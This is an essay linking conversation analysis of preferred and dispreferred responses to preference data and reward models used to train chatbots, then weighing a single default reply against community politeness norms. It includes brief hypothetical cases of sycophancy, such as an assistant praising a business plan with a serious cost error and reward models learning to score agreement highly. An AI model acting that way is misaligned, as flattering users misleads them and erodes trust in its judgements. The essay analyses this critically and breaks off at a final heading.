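# Variation in what counts as a preferred response, and the problem of encoding it in AI systems

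## What a preferred response is

When one English speaker asks another "How are you?", the expected answer is "Fine", even from someone who has had a dreadful week. Conversation analysts, the sociologists and linguists who study recordings of ordinary talk, call this a preferred response, meaning a reply that is expected by convention and given promptly and without excuse. A dispreferred response is one that by convention needs delay, softening or an explanation. The usual example is turning down an invitation.

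People who train AI systems also talk about preferences, but they mean which of two machine-written replies a person picked. Training a system on these choices does not by itself teach it what people are expected to do in a given practice, though the two senses are easy to confuse. Those expectations differ between communities, situations and people, so anyone who builds a system that talks to millions of users has to decide which ones it should meet.

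### Why "fine"

In *The routine as achievement*, Schegloff (1986) studied how people open telephone calls and sorted answers to "How are you?" by how they affect the talk that follows. "Fine" and "OK" are neutral answers that let the exchange close, perhaps after a "That's good", so the callers can move on. After "terrific" or "awful", the person who asked more or less has to ask what happened, and the person who answered has to tell. People who would rather not tell hold back the informative answer, good or bad, so "fine" serves more to leave the subject alone for now than to report on someone's health.

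Small departures from the routine answer convey a lot. In one of the calls, a woman named Agnes says she is "pretty good" and immediately starts talking about an operation on her toe. Gail Jefferson, one of the field's founders, had shown that a qualified answer like this can hint at trouble without forcing the subject. Tone matters more than wording, so a gloomy "wonderful" is likely to get a "what's wrong". Harvard Health's *I see you, but don't ask me how I'm doing*, an essay by a patient, describes dropping the routine altogether and answering "Anxious", with scans due the next week. The people who had asked stalled as they tried to work out how to be casual about something so serious.

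Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis in the 1960s, argued in *Everyone has to lie* (1975) that its title is true. Still, saying "fine" when you are not involves little deception if both people know what the answer is for. *Everybody has to lie* (2019), a short piece by discourse researchers at Loughborough University, points out that a colleague may gather from the way someone says "fine thanks" that they are not fine and are not going to say more.

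### Paired turns and unequal replies

"How are you?" and "Fine" form an adjacency pair. *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) gives the standard definition: two adjacent utterances, produced by different speakers in a fixed order, where the type of the first limits what can count as the second. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. The basic rule is that once a speaker has produced a recognisable first part, they should stop and the next speaker should supply a second part of the matching type.

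This rule is a norm, meaning that members of a community expect each other to follow it. Goodwin and Heritage (1990), in *Conversation Analysis*, state explicitly that the adjacency pair does not describe a statistical regularity. Many greetings go unanswered, but the rule still holds because people notice the missing reply, draw conclusions about the person who didn't give it, and feel entitled to do so.

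An invitation can be accepted or declined, and either response completes the pair, but Sacks, Schegloff and their colleague Anita Pomerantz found that speakers do not treat the two as equal alternatives. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) reprints the two examples that the field keeps returning to, both from a single telephone call. In one, Rose asks why Bea doesn't come and see her sometimes. Bea starts to answer before Rose has finished speaking, and her entire reply is "I would like to".

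Rose also invites Bea over for a cup of coffee that same morning, and this time Bea can't come. Her reply goes in stages:

- **Delay.** She murmurs, breathes, and says "Well".
- **Softening.** She tells Rose that the offer is "awfully sweet of you", and only then refuses, by saying that she doesn't *think* she can make it.
- **Excuse.** After more hesitation she explains that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

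Bea made a sound 151 milliseconds after Rose stopped speaking. Her first word after the opening noises and the "Well" came at 767 milliseconds, and her refusal came later.

People take all this trouble to protect face, their own and each other's public self-image. A bare "no" might suggest that Bea does not care for Rose's company. The newspaper ad is a good excuse because it has nothing to do with Rose. Heritage makes the same point in *Conversation Analysis*, a later handbook chapter with the same title as the 1990 review, using a call in which a man named Michael turns down an offer to do some shopping for his family. Michael waits 0.7 seconds, calls the offer "most kind", and declines because two boys are still at home. The caller presumably did not know about the boys, so the refusal cannot reflect badly on him or imply that he should not have offered.

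Listeners quickly notice early signs of a dispreferred response. In an exchange that Pomerantz analysed, one speaker asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker asks "Nothing special?", which lets the other agree by answering "No."

### Expected is not the same as wished for

The term "preferred" is slightly misleading because it sounds like a description of what somebody wants. Heritage says that it refers to institutionalised practices of talk, not private desires, and Pillet-Shore (2017) makes the same distinction in *Preference organization*. A guest can accept a dinner invitation in a quarter of a second while dreading the dinner. Guests who have to refuse will hesitate, thank the host and explain, even when they long to go.

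Responses to self-criticism are good evidence that the practice depends on face and not on agreement as such. If a friend says "I'm hopeless at this", agreeing would hurt. Pomerantz found that people who disagree with such remarks do so without the usual delay and softening. Heritage adds that talk that follows the pattern goes unremarked, but someone who refuses promptly or accepts after a delay seems to be showing their "real" feelings.

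Textbooks state the claim about delay too simply. Kendrick and Torreira timed 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals on the telephone, of which 123 were acceptances and 72 were refusals. The most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both. They differed only in the long gaps, with 25% of refusals starting after roughly 700 milliseconds, compared with 8.9% of acceptances. The pattern became clearer when Kendrick and Torreira also sorted replies by wording, separating plain acceptances from hedged ones ("Yes, as far as I know") and softened refusals from flat ones.

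| Type of reply | Number | Commonest gap before the first word | Replies starting late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | 87 | 275 ms | 2.3% after 700 ms |
| Hedged acceptance | 36 | 500 ms | 25% after 700 ms |
| Softened refusal | 54 | 325 ms | 31.5% after 700 ms |
| Flat refusal | 18 | 50 ms before the other speaker finished | none after 800 ms |

Delay goes with hedging more than with "no". In *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context*, Robinson (2020) set out to explain anomalies of this kind in answer timing and reached a similar conclusion from different data. He examined 249 yes-or-no questions that people asked to get information in videotaped American conversations. Conditional answers looked dispreferred, but an unconditional "no" looked no more dispreferred than an unconditional "yes". Such questions put less at stake than invitations do, so this finding does not overturn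 the contrast between Bea's two replies. But it does mean that we can't define the preferred response simply as the one that says yes.

### Preference in machine learning

Preference data are records of which of two or more machine replies a person chose. Typically a rater reads a user's message and two candidate replies, A and B, and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes in a message and a reply and puts out one number, a score for how much people would favour that reply. The formula connecting scores to choices goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

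P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks A when offered A and B, rA and rB are the scores of the two replies, and exp is e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A leads by 1 point the probability is about 0.73, and if it leads by 2 it is about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

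To fit the reward model, a training program calculates the formula's probability for each choice the raters made, and adjusts the model's internal settings to make those choices jointly as probable as it can. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Some methods skip the separate reward model and apply the same formula to the chatbot directly.

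### What the second sense leaves out

Suppose a user asks for help turning down an invitation to a cousin's party. Draft A just says no, while draft B also includes thanks and an excuse. Of 100 raters, 70 pick B. The formula then gives B a score about 0.85 higher than A's, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30.

That figure could have several explanations. Every rater may lean towards B but waver. Perhaps 70 raters come from a community where a bare refusal is rude, and 30 from one where a made-up excuse is worse. Or everyone may share the same manners, but 30 of them pictured a cousin they speak to every day. These cases all produce the same score, and training the chatbot to maximise it will push the chatbot towards B for everybody, including the people for whom B is wrong.

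The losing reply also has a different status in conversation than in preference data. In conversation, a dispreferred response is still a proper response, with a proper way of giving it, and more than a third of the replies that Kendrick and Torreira timed were refusals. Bea can turn down coffee and still follow the practice, as long as she refuses in the usual way. In preference data, the losing reply is only an example of what to produce less of, so if raters tend to pick replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

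A defender of reward models could plausibly argue that a model can learn both when and how to refuse, because its score depends on the user's message as well as the reply. For this to work, raters must have seen enough comparisons that called for a tactful refusal and preferred it to a false yes, and whatever made the refusal appropriate must have appeared in the text.

The record of a choice can't show whether a rater merely disliked a reply or would hold someone to account for it. If one rater finds draft A a little cold and another would stop speaking to a cousin who replied that way, the data record the same choice for both.

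### Three sources of variation

The preferred response to a greeting varies by community. Speakers of Kasigau, a Bantu language of southern Kenya, may greet someone by asking whether they have woken well, and the reply is "I have woken" (UCLA's *Important Concepts for the Analysis of Greetings*). Wolof greetings in Senegal can take many more turns. The Harvard Health essay reports that Germans ask "How's it going?" only of people whose answer they want to hear, and that "fine" strikes Russians as tone-deaf. These are one patient's impressions, the one about Russians backed by a newspaper opinion piece, and they serve better as illustrations than as evidence about Germans or Russians.

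Which response is preferred depends on the situation and on the speakers' roles. Coupland, Coupland and Robinson (1992), in *How are you?*, analysed how elderly people answered a scripted "How are you?" at the start of interviews about their health care, and argued that speakers negotiate such small talk rather than merely recite it. "Fine" is probably harder to say in that setting, since illness is about to become the topic anyway. Pillet-Shore reports that at parent-teacher conferences, teachers readily praise a pupil but hesitate to criticise, while parents readily criticise their own child and treat praise as delicate. In one of Kendrick and Torreira's calls, a woman named Joy is offered some frozen fruit as thanks for a favour and refuses with "for goodness sake" and no softening. Accepting might have suggested that she had done the favour for the fruit.

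The meaning of a response can depend on the person giving it. *The routine as achievement* notes that people learn each other's style, and may know that "okay" from one particular friend means things are bad. Someone who hasn't known the friend for a while couldn't tell this from the word alone.

### Two ways of getting a person wrong

An AI system designed to take account of its user can fail in two ways that people often confuse. Overfitting to the user means inferring too much from scarce or one-sided evidence about them, which leads to errors in new situations. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it.

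A user fixing a program on a train might twice ask for shorter answers. The assistant concludes that the user is a terse person, and a week later it replies with one brisk line when the user mentions a death in the family. It has inferred too much from two hurried requests. An assistant can also read its user correctly and still respond badly. After a year of conversations, it might rightly learn that the user loves encouragement, and then praise a business plan that has a serious error in the costs.

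A system can misjudge what the user would like, or it can wrongly let what the user would like settle the answer. More evidence about the user tends to correct the first mistake but may well worsen the second. The mistakes are separate, but a system can make both at once, as when it takes one grateful reply to a compliment as proof that the user always wants compliments, and so keeps giving them.

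Politeness is not in itself flattery. Bea's "awfully sweet of you" would have looked like flattery if she had then promised a visit she could not make, but she refused, so Rose knew that Bea would not visit.

### Four views of what a machine should follow

A system could give everyone the same default reply, the one it would give if it knew nothing specific about the user or the setting. It could follow the rules of the user's community, for example by refusing requests or greeting people the way members expect of each other. It could follow the individual user's preferences as far as it can learn them, in the extreme case by using a reward model fitted to that one person. Or it could adapt to the situation and its role in it, so that it might criticize the same user bluntly as an examiner and more gently as a companion.

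## The case for one default reply

Giving everyone the same default reply makes sense if people in different places want roughly the same things from a reply. There is decent evidence that they do, mostly from linguists and anthropologists who compared languages with no common history. They found that greetings, requests and refusals share a lot of structure, but they found less agreement on wording, which a chatbot also has to choose.

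### What makes something a greeting

A fieldworker who doesn't yet speak the local language can usually work out which exchanges are greetings. The linguistic anthropologist Alessandro Duranti proposed six criteria for doing this in a 1997 article on the universal and culture-specific properties of greetings. Indiana University gives them as a bare list, which amounts to the following:

1. The exchange occurs near a boundary of the encounter, usually its start.
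2. It sets up a shared field of perception, so that each person knows the other has seen or heard them.
3. It takes the form of an adjacency pair.
4. Its form and content are fairly predictable.
5. It implicitly marks off a stretch of time and place as one encounter.
6. It identifies the other person as a distinct being worth recognising.

The Kasigau exchange about having woken well meets these criteria, and so does an Italian telephone call that UCLA presents alongside it. Giorgio answers "pronto", the caller asks "Giorgio?", and they exchange "ciao" only after that, because Giorgio first has to work out who is calling. The two exchanges serve the same purpose, although only the Kasigau greeting asks a question.

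Typing "hello" to a chatbot opens an exchange of this kind, and a short, prompt greeting in return is probably acceptable almost anywhere. The fourth criterion causes more trouble for a shared default, because people who know a community can predict its greetings, but those greetings differ from one community to another.

### Replies come due everywhere

In *Sequence organization*, Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020) looked for adjacency pairs in video recordings of families and friends talking in 12 languages from 11 language families. The sample included Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and ǂAkhoe Haiǁom, a Khoisan language of Namibia, and only English and Italian were related to each other.

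The researchers looked at what people do when a reply fails to come, because the adjacency pair is a norm and counting replies would not have settled whether it held. Speakers of all 12 languages tried to get a reply when none came. In a Taiwanese kitchen, a boy asks his mother to save the last of the milk for him, and she says nothing. He asks her at least not to give it to his sister, and she stays silent. Then he adds "hao bu hao", literally "good not good", a phrase that Mandarin speakers use to press for an answer, and she agrees. Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, has a set expression that a bystander can use to tell someone, often a child, to answer.

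They also extended the basic pair in the same three places. Before the pair, a student checks that a friend has a games console so that he can suggest bringing it over. Between its two parts, a person asked about "that one" first checks who is meant. After the pair, the person who asked may show that the answer was good enough. The study required at least three clear examples of nearly every type of extension in each language, which is good evidence that the patterns exist but little evidence of how common they are.

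Two of the exceptions would cause problems for a single default. Speakers of ǂAkhoe Haiǁom sometimes "broadcast" remarks, quietly and without looking at anyone, and nobody has to respond. A system that treated every remark as a request for a reply would misinterpret these. Tzeltal hosts must offer food to guests, who routinely refuse several times before they accept an invitation to come in. A host who took the first "no" as final would misunderstand it. The invitations and refusals are ordinary adjacency pairs, so the structure is shared, but knowing it wouldn't tell a newcomer how many refusals to expect.

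### A formula for politeness

The best-known attempt to explain why people everywhere soften some remarks and not others came from Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, who built a general model of polite speech from a detailed study of three unrelated languages. They reissued it, with a new introduction, as the book *Politeness* (1987). In their model, requests, criticisms and refusals threaten face, and the size of the threat is a sum:

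W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the imposition, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious the speaker's culture considers that kind of act. The speaker takes more care as the weight increases.

Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5 and someone wants to borrow a book for a week, which their culture ranks at 2. The model has no units, so these numbers are only illustrative. A close friend has D = 1 and P = 1, so the weight is 4 and "Can I borrow that?" is polite enough. A boss might have D = 3 and P = 3, which raises the weight to 8 and calls for something like "I was wondering if I could possibly borrow that for a few days". If another culture ranks borrowing a book at 4, both totals rise by 2, and the boss still gets the more careful request.

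*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents in social-deduction games, lists strategies a speaker can choose from: being direct, affirming the listener (positive politeness), minimising the imposition (negative politeness), or hinting. The same choice applies to replies, such as turning down an invitation.

This is about the best theoretical support for a single default, since the same formula would serve everybody with different inputs. But culture is one of the inputs, and the linguist Sachiko Ide objected that Japanese speakers often choose polite forms because their social position requires them, without weighing anything up. Adding the inputs together is also a bit suspicious. Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* points out that borrowing a car takes much more politeness than borrowing a book, and a book more than a pen. If a car ranks at 5 and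 a pen at 1, then asking a friend for a car and asking the boss for a pen both weigh 7, though it is hard to believe that the two requests would sound alike.

A system that knows nothing about its user must still assume some value for social distance (D) and power (P). Treating the user as a stranger seems safest, and current models seem to do roughly this. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that human evaluators preferred the models' polite replies to those written by people. It also found that the models relied too heavily on minimising the imposition, even where people prefer to build rapport. So raters can prefer a default overall even if it is too stiff for some situations.

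### How rarely people say thank you

Thanking looks like an obvious candidate for the common core. To check, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, left cameras running unattended in homes and communities where people spoke eight languages on five continents. They collected 1,597 requests, such as asking for the salt, and the responses to them. In the 1,057 cases where the response was clear, the other person did what was asked 928 times and refused 129 times. Helping was the usual outcome in every language.

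The researchers then counted how often the person who had asked expressed gratitude. They defined gratitude broadly, including a nod, "Sweet" after getting a biscuit, and "That's right, you're beautiful" from a speaker of the Australian language Murrinhpatha. Even so, they found it after only 51 of the 928 fulfilled requests, or 5.5%.

| Language | Where recorded | Gratitude after a fulfilled request |
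|---|---|---|
| Cha'palaa | Ecuador | 0% (0 of 96) |
| Siwu | Ghana | about 1% |
| Lao | Laos | about 2% |
| Polish | Poland | about 2% |
| Russian | Russia | about 3% |
| Murrinhpatha | Northern Australia | about 4% |
| Italian | Italy | about 14% |
| English | United Kingdom | 14.5% (18 of 124) |

The study's regression coefficients give the rates for the six languages between Cha'palaa and English. With Siwu as the baseline, only English and Italian had significantly higher rates of thanking. Speakers of both English and Siwu usually said nothing, although the odds of thanking were about 21 times as high in English.

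One argument for a single default is that silence was the normal response to help in all eight languages. According to Floyd and colleagues, this is because people who live together assume they will help each other, and they return the help later. A critic can reply that English and Italian are the outliers, and that a chatbot trained largely on English text may well apply English manners to speakers of every language. Speakers of Lao or Siwu may find a spoken "thank you" bizarre, and Cha'palaa has no conventional way to say it.

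However, the study covered talk among people who knew each other well. Other research suggests that people thank each other more in shops and similar settings, and a chatbot is probably closer to a shop assistant than to a friend or relative. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how often a chatbot should thank a user for uploading a file. It is much better evidence against assuming that a courtesy is universal because English-speaking parents insist on it.

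These lines of research are also less independent than they look. Brown and Levinson both co-wrote *Sequence organization*, and four of their co-authors also worked on the gratitude study.

### Practical reasons for a default

Even if manners varied more than this, giving everyone the same reply would have practical advantages. A developer can test a default once and know roughly what every user will get. Users learn what to expect, and two colleagues who ask the same question can compare answers without wondering how the system has classified each of them. A default also needs no personal data, so the company has no profile of the user's manners to store or leak.

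A single default reply also avoids guessing who people are. People with very different manners speak English as a first or second language, and a name or a spelling mistake is poor evidence of where someone grew up. A wrong guess can insult someone in a way that a bland reply can't.

Some refusals show how this goes wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models turn down harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for instructions on paralysing someone with a knife. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. This treats the user as possibly ill on the basis of one message, even though the advice sounds kind. Li and colleagues argue that such concern can feel like condemnation and provoke the user to contest the refusal, which is plausible, but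 they did not test it on users.

### The averaging problem

This leaves open how a developer should choose the default. If the developer takes it from pooled preference data, the arithmetic creates a problem.

Suppose two countries have equal populations and supply equal numbers of raters, who compare replies A and B. In the first country 90% prefer A, and in the second 30% do, so 60% of all raters prefer A. A reward model that can't distinguish the countries will score A above B by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot will then give A to everyone, including people in the second country, where 70% prefer B.

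Separate reward models for each country would score A higher by ln(9), about 2.20, in the first country and B higher by ln(7/3), about 0.85, in the second. If each country got its own favourite, 80% of people overall would get the reply they prefer. If everyone got A, only 60% would, and the entire loss would be in the second country, where the share would fall from 70% to 30%.

Hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 60% more precisely. But if fewer than a third of the ratings came from the first country, B would win the pooled vote and everyone would get B. A recruitment decision would then have changed the default, even though nobody's manners had changed.

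A survey of everyday norms in 90 societies offers some evidence on how often real countries split this sharply.

### Whether the choice of raters changes the model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the recruitment of raters affects real models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Each person judged five replies on five qualities, including toxicity (rude, disrespectful or threatening language) and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in total. The replies came from a model without safety filters, so some were nasty.

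People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated the replies 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, and the choice of raters changed the models at least modestly. Models trained on women's ratings wrote replies that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and training on ratings from White rather than Black participants raised it slightly less.

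These comparisons do not show what happens when the raters come from a different country. The participants lived in two countries, but the researchers trained separate models for groups defined by gender, politics and ethnicity. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with agreement scores for toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Knowing a person's group therefore does little to predict what that person wants.

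GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Its scores reflect one more standard of what counts as toxic or emotionally aware, and a group that disagrees with this standard could reasonably dispute which model is better.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by about 24 points from the untrained model's level, averaging the ratings cut it by about 23, majority voting by about 16, and keeping only unanimous ratings by about 4. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, which gives some support to the case for a default. But the test measured overall toxicity, not whether people in the minority got replies they liked, which is the problem in the two-country example.

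### Defaults that differ and drift

A default reply is predictable only if it stays the same. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by reason and wording. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, for example by calling the request harmful or illegal, and 23% gave no real reason. Only 6% cited the company's rules.

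Models differ widely in ways the averages don't show. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. GPT-4o is about two years older, so the gap could be due to release date rather than company. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, released in 2024 like GPT-4o, already tended to pass judgement on the request, so the companies apparently started from different defaults.

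Both companies' models then largely stopped apologising, going from apologies in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. People's idea of a polite refusal did not change that much in two years. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the companies intended the change or whether it was a side effect of training for something else.

The models almost never refused the way Bea refuses coffee. None of them hedged, and only about 3% of refusals put an explanation first. A request for help with a crime doesn't deserve the same tact as an invitation to coffee, and a firm "no" may be right. It looks more questionable with prompts about suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude but about 40% of refusals still told users that what they were asking for was wrong.

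A single model's refusals are still predictable. When the researchers collected refusals again from 13 of the models, using a partly different set of prompts, the rate of each feature changed by only about 3 percentage points on average. Users can therefore learn what to expect from the model they have, until the company replaces it.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of a default can accept most of this and still keep their position. Drift is a reason to write the default down, publish it and test each new model against it. A company that tailored its model's manners to each community would face drift in every version, and would find it harder to notice.

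They can also deny that a default has to win a pooled vote. In the earlier example of the cousin's party, some raters disliked a bare refusal and others may have disliked a made-up excuse. A reply that thanks the cousin and declines without inventing anything might offend neither group, even if it is nobody's favourite. A developer could look for such replies by asking people which ones they would find unacceptable, since a choice between A and B shows only which one they prefer. This won't always work, because some situations allow little compromise. A host, for example, either takes a guest's first refusal as final or repeats the invitation.

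The best argument for one default reply is that a system that tailors its replies may guess wrong. In the two-country example, the system could try to give each user their own country's favourite. If it identifies the country correctly with probability q, the share of people who get the reply they prefer is 0.2 + 0.6q, which is 80% with perfect identification and 50% with a coin flip. The default gives 60%, so guessing beats it only when q is above two thirds. The threshold should probably be higher in practice, because a reply based on a wrong guess can offend in ways that an ordinary default doesn't.

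That argument depends on the system having to guess, so it doesn't apply to users who have already said where they live and how they would like to be answered.

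## The case for following the community's rules

An AI system that has its user's location could reply the way people there do instead of guessing. Supporters of this approach think that in many exchanges only the local rules determine which reply is right, so even a kind and tactful person who doesn't know them can get it wrong. The best evidence for this comes from close studies of particular practices.

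### Greeting in a Wolof village

In *Strategies of Status Manipulation in the Wolof Greeting*, Irvine describes a rural village where everybody knows everybody else. Any two people who can see each other have to exchange greetings, even if one must walk hundreds of yards out of the way. In the village plaza, people greet everyone they pass within about a hundred feet, though they can skip someone of low rank when many important people are nearby. Each person gets a separate greeting. Someone who leaves an evening gathering for more than about half an hour has to greet the whole room again.

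The greeting has a fixed order:

1. **Salutation.** The person who approaches says "Peace be with you" in Arabic, the other returns it, and they say each other's names.
2. **Questions.** "How do you do?" gets "I am here only", and "Don't you have peace?" gets "Peace only". The person who approached can go on to ask about the household and about any relative or friend who comes to mind.
3. **Praise.** Both repeat "Thanks be to God" and "Blessed be God", and then the questions may start again.

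When someone asks after a relative in a Wolof greeting, the other person says the relative is well, even if he is on his deathbed, and tells the truth later in the conversation. This resembles the English "fine", except that an English speaker can stop after one question or none. A Wolof speaker who stops at the salutation needs an excuse, such as running for a bus, and one villager told Irvine that the short version was "too brusque and rude".

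The Wolof greeting also establishes who ranks higher. Rank depends mainly on age, sex, caste and personal prestige. The lower-ranking person should approach, speak first and ask the questions, while the higher-ranking person stays put and gives short answers. The Wolof have a proverb about this, "When two persons greet each other, one has shame, the other has glory." Goddard and Wierzbicka (1997), in *Discourse and Culture*, remark that an outsider would never notice this. They contrast the Wolof greeting with the Apache one, a long, motionless silence.

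Ordinary kindness can even be a mistake. Among Wolof speakers, families named Diop and Ndiaye have a joking relationship. When members of the two families meet, one may tell the other that his surname is unpleasant or that his family is greedy for rice, and the other has to insult him back. These insults are one of the few ways two Wolof speakers can greet each other as equals, and a gracious reply would spoil that equality.

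This complicates the idea of a single default reply. The Wolof greeting fits Duranti's criteria well, but nobody can take part in an ordinary one without taking a rank. A user who types "hello" to a chatbot has spoken first, and a chatbot that answers briefly is behaving like the noble. Villagers may well not apply these rules to a machine, but a short, friendly reply isn't neutral everywhere just because English speakers hear it as neutral.

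### Competing for the lower rank

Not everyone wants the higher rank, because it is expensive. High-ranking people are supposed to support low-ranking ones, so a person who greets first, and thereby takes the lower role, hints that they may ask for money at some point. Nobody ever asked Irvine for a gift without first managing to take that role. She eventually learned to take it herself when the requests became overwhelming. Nobles do the same with griots, a low caste of praise-singers, to put off a demand for a present.

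Shopkeepers use greetings to give customers the higher role. A customer who asks "How do you do?" takes the lower role, but the shopkeeper ignores the question and asks the same one back. If the customer answers "I am here only", the roles have switched, and the customer is now the superior who ought to pay a good price and leave a tip. A subtler way to switch roles is to answer a question with "Thanks be to God", which normally belongs to the closing praise. The other person will probably respond with "Blessed be God", which leaves an opening to start asking questions.

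Less often, people compete for the higher role. Irvine retells part of an epic in which a king, Lat Dior, summons a rebellious local chief, Songo Aminata, who refuses to come. The king finally rides into the chief's town with his court, guns and drums. Songo crosses the plaza, holds out his hand and says "Yes, Diop?", a form used only to answer a greeting. The king replies in the same form, "Yes, Ndiaye?", and the two stand forehead to forehead in silence.

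There are limits to how often anyone can ignore questions. When Irvine did it repeatedly, people looked confused and a little angry, and she never saw a Wolof speaker do the same.

A person's rank often doesn't determine who speaks first, so the villagers don't simply obey the rule. But the shopkeeper's trick works only because the customer knows what asking the questions implies. People who bend the rule for their own ends rely on everyone else to understand it. To pick a reply on a user's behalf, a machine would therefore need to know both the rule and whether the user wants a gift or wants to avoid giving one.

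Irvine's account depends heavily on her own sense of how greetings work. She found them hard to record, built her typical example from experience, and suspected that people were more polite than usual around her.

### Forms that Japanese speakers can't avoid

Wolof speakers use their greeting strategically, which is roughly how Brown and Levinson thought politeness works. But Ide and another linguist, Yoshiko Matsumoto, objected that much of Japanese politeness isn't strategic.

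In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Pizziconi sets out their objection to dispute it. One of Matsumoto's examples is the sentence "Today is Saturday". In Japanese it can end in *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, which range from casual to very formal, and the right choice depends on the speaker's relationship to the listener. The speaker has to choose an ending even though the remark isn't a request and threatens nobody's face.

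Ide called the principle behind such choices *wakimae*, or discernment, which means using the forms that fit the ranks and roles of the people involved. She contrasted it with volition, the use of optional strategies such as joking or seeking agreement to get a message across smoothly. Discernment is the minimum people expect, and those who fall short of it offend others and damage their own image. Ide and her colleagues thought both principles operate in every language, but that discernment matters more in Japanese and volition more in American English.

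Matsumoto's other main example is *yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say when they are introduced. It literally means something like "please treat me favourably". In Brown and Levinson's model, speakers show deference by imposing less, but Japanese speakers find this greeting deferential even though it looks like a request made to a stranger.

Defenders of Brown and Levinson have replied to both examples. On the first, they point out that a superior has more power, which raises the weight in the formula even if the content of the remark stays the same. Suppose a remark about the day of the week counts as no imposition, so R = 0. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for borrowing a book, the weight is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a close friend and 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 for a boss. The formula therefore predicts a more formal ending for the boss. Pizziconi objects that these defenders never explain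 why "Today is Saturday" should count as a threat to face, so the formula predicts the right ending but the theory doesn't identify a threat for that ending to soften.

The reply about the greeting is better. Pizziconi argues that the greeting isn't really an imposition, because its humble verb form suits actions that benefit the listener. A student can use the form to offer to write down the class's email addresses for a teacher, but it sounds odd in an offer to write the teacher an essay. A speaker who uses the greeting treats the listener as someone important enough to grant favours. Brown and Levinson's model can account for this, since affirming the listener is one of its strategies.

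Pizziconi concludes that Japanese and English speakers use similar devices for similar reasons, and that cultures differ in what counts as losing face and in how openly people must attend to it. This may be enough to defend the universal theory, but it also supports most of the case for following the community's rules, because anyone writing a reply needs to know exactly what would make that particular listener lose face.

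Ide's picture of speakers who passively obey the system also looks less convincing now. Pizziconi's *Introduction* (2013) to a journal issue on Japanese politeness describes speakers who switch between casual and formal forms within one conversation for effect. Even so, speakers who were teasing a superior went back to the honorific form when they addressed that person directly. Some Japanese firms specialise in teaching business manners, and they drill trainees in honorifics much as foreign-language classes do. Evidently native speakers don't pick up all of these rules just by growing up with them, and at least some are explicit enough to teach.

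### Saying sorry to mean thank you

In Japan, people sometimes apologise when someone does them a favour. Goddard and Wierzbicka think "apology" is a misleading word for this, because in English it implies that the speaker did something bad to the other person. The Japanese speaker only has to feel bad about having inconvenienced someone, however indirectly, and a favour does inconvenience the helper because it takes up their time. A system that relied on the English meaning might reassure the user that they had done nothing wrong, and fail to recognise that they were saying thank you.

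Imai (2023), in *Why do we feel close to a person who expresses gratitude?*, tested whether the apology works as well as thanks. In the study, 671 Japanese university students read a statement that a fictional friend had written for a study-abroad application and gave the friend feedback. The friend replied with one of four messages and asked for help with a second statement. The students then rated how close they felt to the friend on a scale from 1 to 7.

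| The friend's message | Closeness (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| No thanks or apology | 2.85 |
| Apology only | 3.21 |
| Thanks only | 3.47 |
| Thanks and apology | 3.49 |

Thanking made a clear difference, but adding an apology to the thanks had almost no further effect. The apology alone scored in the middle, not significantly different from any of the other messages. Students did see some gratitude in it, rating it 3.06 out of 5 for gratitude, compared with 2.19 for the bare message and 3.98 for the one with thanks.

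This is a point in favour of a general default, since a plain "thank you" did at least as well as the local custom, but I don't think it's a very big one. The friend was a fellow student, and Imai notes that Japanese people are more inclined to thank teachers and other superiors with an apology. The experiment also measured closeness, not whether people did what was expected. A student who apologises to a professor for taking up her time may be giving the preferred response without getting any closer to her.

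### "Be my guest"

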